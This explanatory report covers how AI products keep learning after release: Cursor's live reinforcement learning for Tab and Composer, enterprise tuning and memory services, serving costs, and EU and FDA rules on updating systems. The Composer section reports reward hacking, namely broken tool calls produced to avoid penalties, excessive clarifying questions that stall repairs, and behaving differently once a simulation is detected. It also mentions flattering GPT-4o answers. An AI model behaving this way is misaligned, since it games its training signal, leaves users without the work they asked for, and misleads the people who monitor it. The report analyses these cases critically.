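Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with built-in AI models, retrained two of its models on what users did with the models' output and released new versions several times a day. The two models are Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Nearly everything public about how these systems learn comes from Cursor.

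### Tab and the reward for showing nothing

Whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next change to the code. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. In September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

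Bad suggestions distract people, so the model has to know when to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, seems to have handled this in 2022 with a small separate model that scored each suggestion on 11 features and hid those below 15%. Cursor changed the weights of the Tab model itself. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

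0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does best by showing only suggestions with a chance above 25%. The actual reward also takes into account the length of a suggestion and jumps to other places in the code.

Training turns these rewards into changes in the weights with a rule called the policy gradient:

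∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

J is the average reward, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward for that action. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves them in that direction, a rejected one moves them a third as far in the opposite direction, and an action with a reward of 0 doesn't move them.

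The rule works only if the actions came from the model being updated. After one update, the recorded suggestions belong to an older model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and record how users respond before the next update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the next data took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 checkpoints a day. Because each update depends on a release, a long safety evaluation before each release would stall the learning. Jain doesn't describe any test between the update and the release.

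The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a proportional rise, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 25 of the new model's 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. The gain came almost entirely from interrupting people less, which was the purpose of the reward.

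### Composer and the five-hour cycle

Composer handles longer requests, such as finding and fixing a bug. It reads files, edits them and runs commands through tool calls, structured instructions that other software carries out. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. In a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulating the programmer is much harder than simulating the programmer's computer, and that learning from real sessions avoids this problem.

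Each cycle starts with a checkpoint that Cursor has released through Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses a model for the user. The editor records how users respond to the model's output, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which it uses to calculate adjustments to all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if no results are significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours.

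One of these suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its tasks as much larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the median request is only 390 characters long. CursorBench is a demanding test of coding, but Jackson and colleagues name no test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. They also seem to compare each checkpoint with the one before it, so small declines could add up over more than 30 possible releases a week.

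Keeping the test separate from the training data is also difficult. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announced a later model, reports that an old copy of the company's code got into the training data by accident and gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

Cursor tested the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on real traffic. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited fell by 10.3%.

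### Two ways of gaming the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a good reward, or escapes a bad one, without doing what the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

In the first, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained a broken call, so the model was never penalized for them. The post describes them as deliberate, but the policy gradient can produce them without the model planning anything. Real attempts at hard tasks often failed, so training made them less likely. Broken calls had no effect on the weights, so their share of the model's output on hard tasks grew. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

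In the second, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function, but hasn't published the change.

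An invented reward shows why this happens. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept earns −0.2 on average, so the model asks a question instead. If an unnecessary question earned −0.3, the model would make any edit with more than a 35% chance of being kept. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which is useful there because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But when a programmer asks an agent for a repair, a question from the agent delays the repair.

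Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, and their complaints help to expose faults in the reward. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet. Users of GPT-4o liked many of the flattering answers that OpenAI later withdrew, and a programmer may keep an edit for months without noticing that it has a security hole. Cursor found both of the published cases, and both had symptoms that an engineer could count. A fault that made users slightly happier would be much harder to catch.

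Simulated training has the same weakness. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one, it worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulation and then tries tricks it doesn't use in production. This supports the case for training on real sessions, though the podcast comes from an investor and interviews the people who built the system.

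### What the gains are worth

Tab and Composer are the clearest evidence so far that a paid product can learn by updating its model's weights. The learning is pooled across users and, for Composer, gated. The two products also weaken the claim that serving costs rule out frequent weight changes. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor sent new weights to its servers after every step by transmitting only the changes. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, each update to the roughly trillion-parameter model was a handful of gigabytes, while a full copy at one byte per parameter would be about a thousand.

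The size of the benefit is less certain. If users had kept 80 of every 100 edits, a rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rate, sample size, margin of error or number of cycles. They also measured whether edits survived, which is close to what the model was trained on. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o had the same weakness. No outside group has repeated the measurement. Small gains could add up if they continued for months, but Cursor hasn't published results over a long enough period to tell.

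Tab learned when programmers in general want a suggestion, and Composer learned which edits they tend to keep, but neither training loop is designed to remember what one programmer said yesterday. If the invoice agent learned this way, the accountant's correction about the coffee machines would join billions of tokens from other firms and change the shared model very slightly. On Tuesday the agent would probably book the bill under repairs again. This kind of learning fits Patel's observation about how many users such products need, but it falls well short of the learner he wants.

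### How much came from simulation

Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5, released in May, both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor further trained Composer 2 on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in environments built to resemble real Cursor sessions. The model made several attempts at each task from the same starting point, which real users would be unlikely to tolerate. The main text of the technical report does not describe any training on live users.

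Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, the company put the share for additional training and reinforcement learning at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Neither figure separates simulated sessions from other training, or shows how much the training improved the model. But every method of reinforcement learning that Cursor describes for these two models ran in simulation, and Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor hasn't said how much, if anything, live training contributed to either model.

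Progress between versions was also much larger than the live gains, as far as such different measures can be compared. Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis's independent index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for the leader, at $0.44 per task against $4.14. These results are evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's performance at a job by training it before release and then shipping it as an ordinary version.

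Some of that training targeted weaknesses that people often cite as reasons to want continual learning. One is that agents lose important details when they summarise a long session, as Patel found. Composer 2 writes its own summaries during training, and the reward for the finished task applies to the summaries as well as the code, so summaries that lose something important become less likely. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the model had made a mistake, then trained the model to make the same predictions without the hint as it would with it. This is close to the on-policy self-distillation that Patel favours. Cursor used it on a model of about a trillion parameters, far larger than those in the published experiments, but released no comparison showing how much it helped.

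### One customer, other products

Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 don't mention such a version, so there is no confirmation that it reached customers. Tailoring is hard with Cursor's method because live rewards are noisy and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. A customer with a thousandth of Composer's traffic might take up to seven months to supply as much data as all users supply in five hours. Tailoring might need less data than that, since it would start from a model that already worked well, but the company's code would change a good deal in the meantime.

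It isn't clear whether the live loop still runs. Composer 1.5 is the only version with published gains from it, and Cursor removed that model's documentation on 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and that month Cursor's *Grok 4.6* said Composer was not being withdrawn. But by early November, the menu of models on the company's home page listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. The editor became Grok Build at the end of that month, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

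The newer Grok models learned from Cursor's users in a more ordinary way. Cursor and SpaceX's AI division trained Grok 4.5 together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with agents, and it came out as a named version. Part of the reason may be the emphasis on long tasks, since Grok 4.7's reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that take many hours. When Jackson and colleagues wrote their post, Composer usually got a user's reaction within an hour. They expected agents that work for hours in the background to get rarer but clearer feedback, which suits a five-hour retraining cycle less well.

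In September 2025 Jain called Cursor's approach unusual and wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. It is unknown how many have adopted it since. A developer that updates a model several times a day under one name has little need to announce it, so silence from other companies would be weak evidence that they don't do the same. Someone who chose Composer 1.5 under Auto in the morning might have been using different weights under the same name by the evening.

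## What companies buy: tuning and memory kept to one customer

Cursor never confirmed that any organisation received its own version of Composer, but other vendors sell learning that stays with one customer. Some tune a model on the customer's documents or records of past work and keep the result for that customer alone. Others sell external memory for the customer's agents. In late 2026 the large vendors were adding memory to their products but taking different approaches to tuning. OpenAI was closing its tuning service, Microsoft had paused one and was trying out another, and Amazon was expanding its own.

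### Tuning services, open and closing

OpenAI used to recommend fine-tuning. It described how the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its recommendations to job seekers, which cut the length of its prompts by 80% and let Indeed increase its messages from under a million a month to about 20 million. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI was still telling businesses in 2025 that a GPT model was like a suit from a shop and a fine-tuned one was like a tailored suit.

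OpenAI changed course on 7 May 2026, when it stopped new organisations from tuning models. On 2 July it also shut out existing customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will end tuning for everyone else, according to its schedule. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that happens on 14 January, so a customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day can use the result for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. The GPT-5 family wasn't on the list of models customers could tune, according to an April reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?*

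In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a customer asked whether the money spent on tuning GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted, and someone else guessed that OpenAI was short of chips. Tessl links the withdrawal to better general models, which reduce the need for tuning. If Tessl is right, the closure is evidence of weak demand for this kind of learning, but a chip shortage would mean only that OpenAI had more profitable uses for its chips. The closure applies only to self-serve tuning, so OpenAI may still tune models for large customers by arrangement.

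Microsoft announced Copilot Tuning in May 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft announces Copilot Tuning, enabling organizations to train models using their data* (2025) gave the example of a law firm whose model would draft documents using what it had learned about particular clients. Copilot Tuning was open only to customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, an employee selects documents, and the system copies them and trains a model on the copy for one agent. The copy doesn't change when the documents do, so the firm has to tune the agent again to keep it up to date. This is some way from learning on the job, because the accountant's correction about the coffee machines would reach the model only if somebody put it in a document and tuned the agent again.

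The public preview began in April 2026, and Microsoft paused the service four months later. It discarded any tuning that hadn't finished by 20 August, but agents that already had a tuned model kept it. Microsoft told customers that tuning would return in another product, Copilot Studio, and planned a general release from December. The new version would have a "skill-based architecture", which Microsoft didn't define in its notice. In other agent products, a skill is a file of written instructions. If Microsoft means the same, some of the learning will move from the model's weights into text.

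Microsoft's more ambitious service builds a practice environment from a firm's own workflows, with stand-ins for the real tools, and trains a model there using reinforcement learning. *Frontier Tuning* (2026) announced it in June as a private preview run by Microsoft's engineers. Microsoft claims that the system improves with each interaction, but it hasn't published how often the weights change or what tests a new version must pass. According to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026), the dairy company Land O'Lakes, an early customer, tuned a copy of a Microsoft model on thousands of documents, Teams messages and emails to automate parts of its butter formulation. Bersin's own company is another early customer.

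In November Microsoft went further and offered to license the weights of some models. NetNewsLedger's *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (2026) reports that the offer is for trusted customers and that Microsoft hasn't promised everyone unrestricted access.

The published results look impressive, but they all come from Microsoft or its customers. Microsoft's human resources department raised the share of tasks its agent completed from 13% to 87%. In Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, AT&T reports that a tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at analysing its 5G network, at a fiftieth of the cost. The most relevant case is Woven by Toyota, which writes software for automated driving. It tuned a small coding model on its past fixes for breaches of MISRA, a coding standard for vehicles, then tested it on cases where people had to rework fixes from stronger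 general models. The tuned model's fix was ready to use in 44% of these cases, at less than a tenth of the cost.

This is close to a firm teaching a model with its own corrections. But the figure covers only cases where the general models had failed, which favours the tuned model because almost any different model would succeed at some of them. It leaves out the cases where the general models succeeded and the tuned one might have failed. Woven also didn't report how the general models would have done with the same history of fixes in their context.

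Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has kept adding to its tuning services. Since December 2025, customers have been able to tune Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model with reinforcement learning, using either a set of rules or another AI model to score the answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025) claims an average accuracy gain of 66% over the untuned models. Customers who want deeper changes can use Nova Forge to start from an early checkpoint of a Nova model and mix their own data with Amazon's training data (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*).

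### Memory for teams and agents

Memory products are easier to buy, and none requires the customer to train anything. Anthropic sells memory as part of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on behalf of other companies. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer reports that its agents make 97% fewer errors on the first attempt, at 27% lower cost, because they extract lessons from every session. The customer also values being able to inspect the memory, which stays within its own workspace. Wisedocs, which checks documents, says memory of recurring problems made its checks 30% faster. Anthropic chose these testimonials, so they are probably among the best results.

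In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called dreaming as a research preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and reorganises the memory. Patel and the Google researchers use "dreaming" for methods that change a model's weights, but Anthropic's version changes only what the agent can look up. In Zhang's experiments, agents did worse after repeatedly rewriting their lessons, which is a reason to test such a feature over months of use.

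Amazon added a similar function to its agent service in December 2025 so that agents could learn from their earlier work. By August 2026 customers could also isolate memories by user or by tenant (one customer's separate part of a cloud service), according to HKU SPACE's *ICYMI* (2026). Microsoft scheduled a Copilot memory that draws on a person's past chats for general release in mid-September 2026, and in November it announced Copilot Workspaces, where colleagues and agents share the same context, according to NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026).

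| Product | What learns | Who can use it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI self-serve fine-tuning | Weights | Existing, active customers | New tuning ends on 6 January 2027 |
| Copilot Tuning | Mainly weights | Firms with 5,000 or more licences | Paused in August; replacement planned |
| Frontier Tuning | Weights, written skills and the software around the model | Selected firms | Private preview from June |
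| Microsoft's licensed weights | Weights | Trusted customers | Announced in November |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock | Weights | Amazon's cloud customers | On sale since December 2025 |
| Amazon AgentCore Memory | External memory | Amazon's cloud customers | On sale, with memories isolated by user or tenant |
| Claude Managed Agents memory | External memory | Developers | On sale; dreaming is a research preview |

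### Why customers want their lessons kept apart

Companies that buy AI services often insist that the vendor not train on their data. Several speakers stressed this at an event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, and the host supposed that most companies building AI applications have customer contracts that make it very hard to learn from use. In its guide, Microsoft promises to use the copied documents only for tuning and not to share them between tenants. Amazon promises that a customer's data will stay within its controlled environment. Microsoft also uses customers' worry about their data to sell against its rivals. In the keynote published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), it contrasts its tuned models with "a shared model that learns from everyone".

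Customers want such terms because pooled learning can leak one customer's secrets to another. If a vendor trained one model on thousands of firms' invoices, a question about coffee-machine leases might draw out the discount that a competitor had negotiated. Siloed learning limits such leaks to colleagues within the firm, which can still be serious if, for instance, the invoices reveal what the firm pays a consultant. Microsoft addresses this risk in Frontier Tuning by giving each tuned model the access rules of the data it learned from. In Copilot Tuning, the copied documents keep the permissions from the day of tuning, and the firm's rules on retention and data loss don't carry over to the copy. Someone also has to keep the list of people who can use the agent up to date.

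Copilot Tuning avoids the difficulty of deleting a single fact from a model's weights by deleting the whole model. When an administrator deletes a tuned agent, the system also deletes its model and the copied documents, and Microsoft keeps the data for two years at most. A firm that had to remove a former employee's records from the weights would therefore delete the model and tune a new one without them. This is a nuisance, but it affects only that firm. If a model shared by many customers were restored to an earlier checkpoint, every customer would lose what the model had learned since.

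Some start-ups hope to get part of the benefit of pooling without training on customers' data. Arjun Karanam, a founder of Trajectory, which sells tools for continual learning, told the Sequoia audience that a vendor can measure the general characteristics of customers' data, generate artificial data to match, and train on that, but he gave no results. The vendor would also need to check that the artificial examples don't reproduce real details, a risk that grows as they more closely resemble the originals.

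Karanam sorts lessons by how many people they apply to. If a tool keeps failing when agents call it in a certain way, it fails for every customer, so he would train the fix into the model. He would put one user's dislike of a feature in the context, along with facts such as a company's removal from a stock exchange. For lessons in between, he expects learning specific to each organisation. On this view, the coffee-machine rule never needs to leave the firm, and a provider could respect the privacy terms and still improve its shared model with lessons that reveal nothing confidential.

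### What it costs to serve private weights

Patel's estimate that a private copy could cost one person over a hundred times as much depends on batching, in which many requests go through the same weights together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, and it reads them once for the whole batch. If L is the cost of reading the weights, c the cost of the computation that each request needs, and n the number of requests in the batch, then

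cost per request = L ÷ n + c

Requests for a hundred different private models can't share the reading, so each one pays the whole of L.

Adapters avoid most of this cost. A large model's weights are arranged in matrices, and one of these might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. A common kind of adapter leaves this matrix alone and stores two narrow ones, one with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together, they give a full-sized matrix of corrections, which the software adds to the effect of the original. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated corrections. The two narrow matrices have

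2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 entries

which is 0.8% of the original. A provider could store 128 such adapters in the space of one copy of the matrix. For a thousand customers, the shared matrix and all the adapters would take up about 8.8 times the space of the matrix alone, while full copies would take up a thousand times.

Adapters also allow batching, because every request uses the same large matrix and only the small correction differs. Suppose L is 100 and c is 1, which are invented values, and each adapter adds 0.8% to both.

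| Cost per request | 100 customers, one request each | One customer, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 2 | 2 |
| Shared model with an adapter per customer | 2.8 | 2 |
| Private copy per customer | 101 | 2 |

For a hundred small customers, private copies cost about fifty times as much as a shared model, while adapters cost about 40% more than a shared model. For one customer with plenty of traffic, all three options cost almost the same. This supports the possibility Patel left open that adapters could spare small customers most of the cost of private weights. The real figures depend on the chips and on how evenly requests arrive, and the provider must still pay to train and test each adapter. Microsoft hasn't explained why Copilot Tuning required 5,000 licences, but a firm of that size could fill far more batches than a small one.

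A tuned model can also be cheap because it is small. If the base model cost a fiftieth as much to read and run, even a lone request to a private copy would cost 101 ÷ 50, or about 2, the same as a request to the large shared model. This low cost seems to be Microsoft's main selling point. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged the company's reasoning model roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, which was well behind the leaders. Yet Microsoft claims that tuned versions match GPT-5.4 on Excel tasks with up to ten times the efficiency. Tuning can also save money on prompts, as it did for Indeed, because the customer no longer sends the same long instructions with every request. A large memory has the opposite effect, because each note the agent retrieves makes the prompt longer.

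Buyers may therefore pay for private weights to do familiar work cheaply, even if the model learns nothing more. AT&T's comparison was as much about cost as quality, and a model needs tuning only once for a network analysis that never changes.

### Industry, firm and department

Patel doubted that anyone would build a training pipeline for each small task. One reply is that vendors could specialise models in stages. A company selling legal software could tune a general model for law, then tune the result for each country's law. A large law firm could tune that version on its own work, and its tax department could tune it once more. Each stage would have to add only what the previous one lacked, and the context could supply the rest.

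Parts of this already exist. Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic are developing a health model that the clinic will own and use in its own hospitals first. They plan to offer it to other organisations later, which would make it an industry layer. EY, the accounting firm, is combining a model tuned for tax with information about each client, and plans to give the agent to 75,000 tax staff. Neither project yet adds one firm's tuning to a model that another organisation has tuned for its industry.

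The main objection is that each new base model makes the tuning obsolete, because the numbers in an adapter would be meaningless if added to a new model's weights. Tuning separate layers for the industry, each firm and each department multiplies the work. If one legal model served 50 firms with ten departments each, a new base model would require 1 + 50 + 500 = 551 rounds of tuning, and each firm would have to wait for the industry layer before starting its own.

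Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on how long the base model stays in use and how much tuning improves it. Suppose tuning costs $40,000 and each point on the firm's own test is worth $1,000 a month. The untuned model scores 70 and the tuned one 80, so tuning pays for itself in four months. After six months a new model arrives that scores 78 without tuning. If tuning raises the new model only to 82, the firm needs ten months to recover the second $40,000, and by then the next model will probably have arrived. If tuning cost $10,000, the firm would recover the money in two and a half months. Fast progress in general models weakens the case for tuning unless tuning also gets cheaper. Karanam claims that a round of tuning with Trajectory's product takes about 15 minutes of human work, not counting the training itself.

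The objection applies most strongly to the weights. The firm keeps its tuning material, such as Woven's record of past fixes, and can use it on the next model. It also keeps its tests if it has stored them somewhere safe. OpenAI is closing both its tuning platform and its platform for customers' tests, and directs users to a separate tool. Microsoft won't move Copilot Tuning agents to the new service automatically, and had not yet explained how customers could reuse the models they had trained.

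Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that companies should own this material. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* reports his advice to build a "learning loop" of private tests, training on company data and searchable knowledge, which would outlast any one model. He also objects to providers that get smarter from their customers' use, and Cloud Wars quotes him saying "what you create should belong to you". Microsoft sells the services such a loop would run on. Javaid Sofi replies in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that owning the loop isn't enough unless a firm can also move it between cloud providers. Otherwise the cloud company would create the lock-in that Patel expects from AI developers. The rules that Spark's agents wrote would be easy to move because they are plain text, but a practice environment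 that Microsoft's engineers built around Microsoft's tools probably wouldn't be.

Layers look most promising for large organisations whose work changes slowly and leaves good records, as with MISRA fixes. The small firm with the invoices would gain much less from them, because it has one accountant and only a few corrections a week. A written rule about coffee machines costs that firm almost nothing, and it still works when the vendor replaces the model.

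### Whether firms blame the lack of learning

The most cited survey on this point is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from Project NANDA at MIT. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects in the first half of 2025. They concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and that the main obstacle was that most systems don't retain feedback or adapt to their setting. One corporate lawyer said ChatGPT was good for first drafts but didn't remember clients' preferences or learn from earlier edits.

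Critics had reason to attack the 95% figure. It comes from a finding that about 60% of organisations had looked at tools built for particular tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the success rate was therefore a quarter. The researchers described these numbers as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews rather than company accounts. Managers who attend a conference and agree to answer questions about AI may also differ from other managers.

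The finding about learning is weaker still. When the researchers asked people to rate the barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools ranked first and concern about output quality second. The complaints about feedback came from other questions, and a manager can agree that a tool should learn even if the project stopped for another reason. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommends such systems, so it isn't a disinterested source.

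The survey is still reasonable evidence that business users noticed the problem and disliked it. It is much weaker evidence of what they would pay to fix it, and no evidence of whether the fix has to be in the weights. The lawyer's complaint was about preferences and past edits, many of which a memory product could record. Most of the products described here came out after the survey, so respondents were judging tools that remembered less than those a firm could buy by late 2026.

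## How law treats systems that keep learning after release

For most office work, the law allows a model to keep learning after release. A firm can let an agent that sorts invoices update itself every night without asking a regulator, though privacy law still covers any personal details on the invoices. The rules are stricter where a mistake could injure people or make them lose a job. The European Union's AI Act and American medical device law, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces, both have explicit provisions on learning in such systems.

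### When an update makes a new system

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows for learning after release. Its definition of an AI system includes software that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or policing, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can argue that a system with a listed purpose isn't high-risk because it does only minor preparatory work. Article 6 rules out that argument if the system profiles people, as software that ranks job applicants normally does.

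Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as any change after release that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, sets out this definition.

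Under Article 43(4), changes to a continuously learning system or its performance don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A provider therefore has to describe the changes before the first sale, so announcing only that its system will learn isn't enough.

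How precise that description must be is unclear. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses software to screen job applications. The retailer might retrain the software on the latest twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. The retailer might also adjust the scoring in the vendor's settings, which changes who reaches the shortlist without changing the code. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether any of these is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE wants the European Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines.

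Under Article 43, providers of hiring systems do their own assessments, although the Commission can later require an outside assessor. Medical devices often need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become input for later operation. Suppose a hiring agent shortlists 60 men and 40 women from equally good applicants, and managers hire six of the men and four of the women. If the agent learns from these totals, it will favour men again the following week, although no manager was biased. If it learns from hiring rates, which are 10% for both groups, it will have no reason to prefer either.

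Providers must also monitor the system after release. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, including events that could help identify a substantial modification, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still complies. Recital 155 describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if the incident is widespread.

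These duties are hard to meet when the system changes often. If a rejected applicant complains in June about a decision made in February, an investigator needs the version that made it. A provider that updates weekly would have to keep 52 versions a year, and one on Cursor's five-hour cycle about 1,750. Storing them takes little space if each is a small adapter. An agent that learned from every conversation might have a different version for every decision, and reconstructing any one of them would be much harder. The duties are therefore easier to meet when a system learns in batches.

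None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, so the first providers may have only three months to use it before their duties begin.

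### Who becomes the provider of a modified model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models that most agents run on. Providers must document these models, and providers of the largest ones have further duties because those models could cause widespread harm. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model that its original provider continues to train counts as the same model. A developer that pooled lessons from all its customers would have to keep its documentation up to date, but each update wouldn't legally create a new model.

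The position is different when another company does the training. As CERRE reports, that company can become the provider of the modified model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines offer a rough test based on computing power:

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original

If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A firm that spent 10²⁰ operations on an adapter every week would need more than 600 years to reach it, even if regulators added all the runs together. By contrast, Cursor's own training of Composer 2 used roughly three times as much computing power as the base model's training, or nine times the threshold.

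The computing power used to update a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The fine-tuning on insecure code that misaligned GPT-4o would fall far below the computing threshold. The rule sensibly spares ordinary customers the paperwork required of model developers, but it also misses small updates that do serious damage.

### The FDA's move from locked algorithms to approved plans

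The FDA used to review AI software mainly as a fixed product. Nearly all the AI devices it authorised were locked, meaning that the same input always gave the same result, and a manufacturer making a significant change had to submit the device again. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency described learning from real-world use as one of the technology's greatest benefits and proposed letting manufacturers submit their planned changes for review along with the device. In 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan of this kind. Congress put these plans, called predetermined change control plans, into law in December 2022. A manufacturer that follows its authorised plan doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan.

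The FDA's final guidance, from December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The **description of modifications** specifies the changes the manufacturer intends to make, whether they will happen automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ by site. The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and release it. The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

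The FDA's list of authorised AI devices passed 1,200 in 2025, and only a small minority had a plan for changes after release. This may reflect caution among manufacturers, but the plans are also new. The guidance leaves room for automatic updates, yet no authorised device is publicly known to retrain a neural network by itself and use the result on patients without the manufacturer testing it first. The closest example is the much simpler iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023. It starts from a patient's body weight and keeps adjusting its doses to that patient. The pump is a siloed learner in a product where mistakes can be dangerous, but adjusting insulin doses is far from learning a job.

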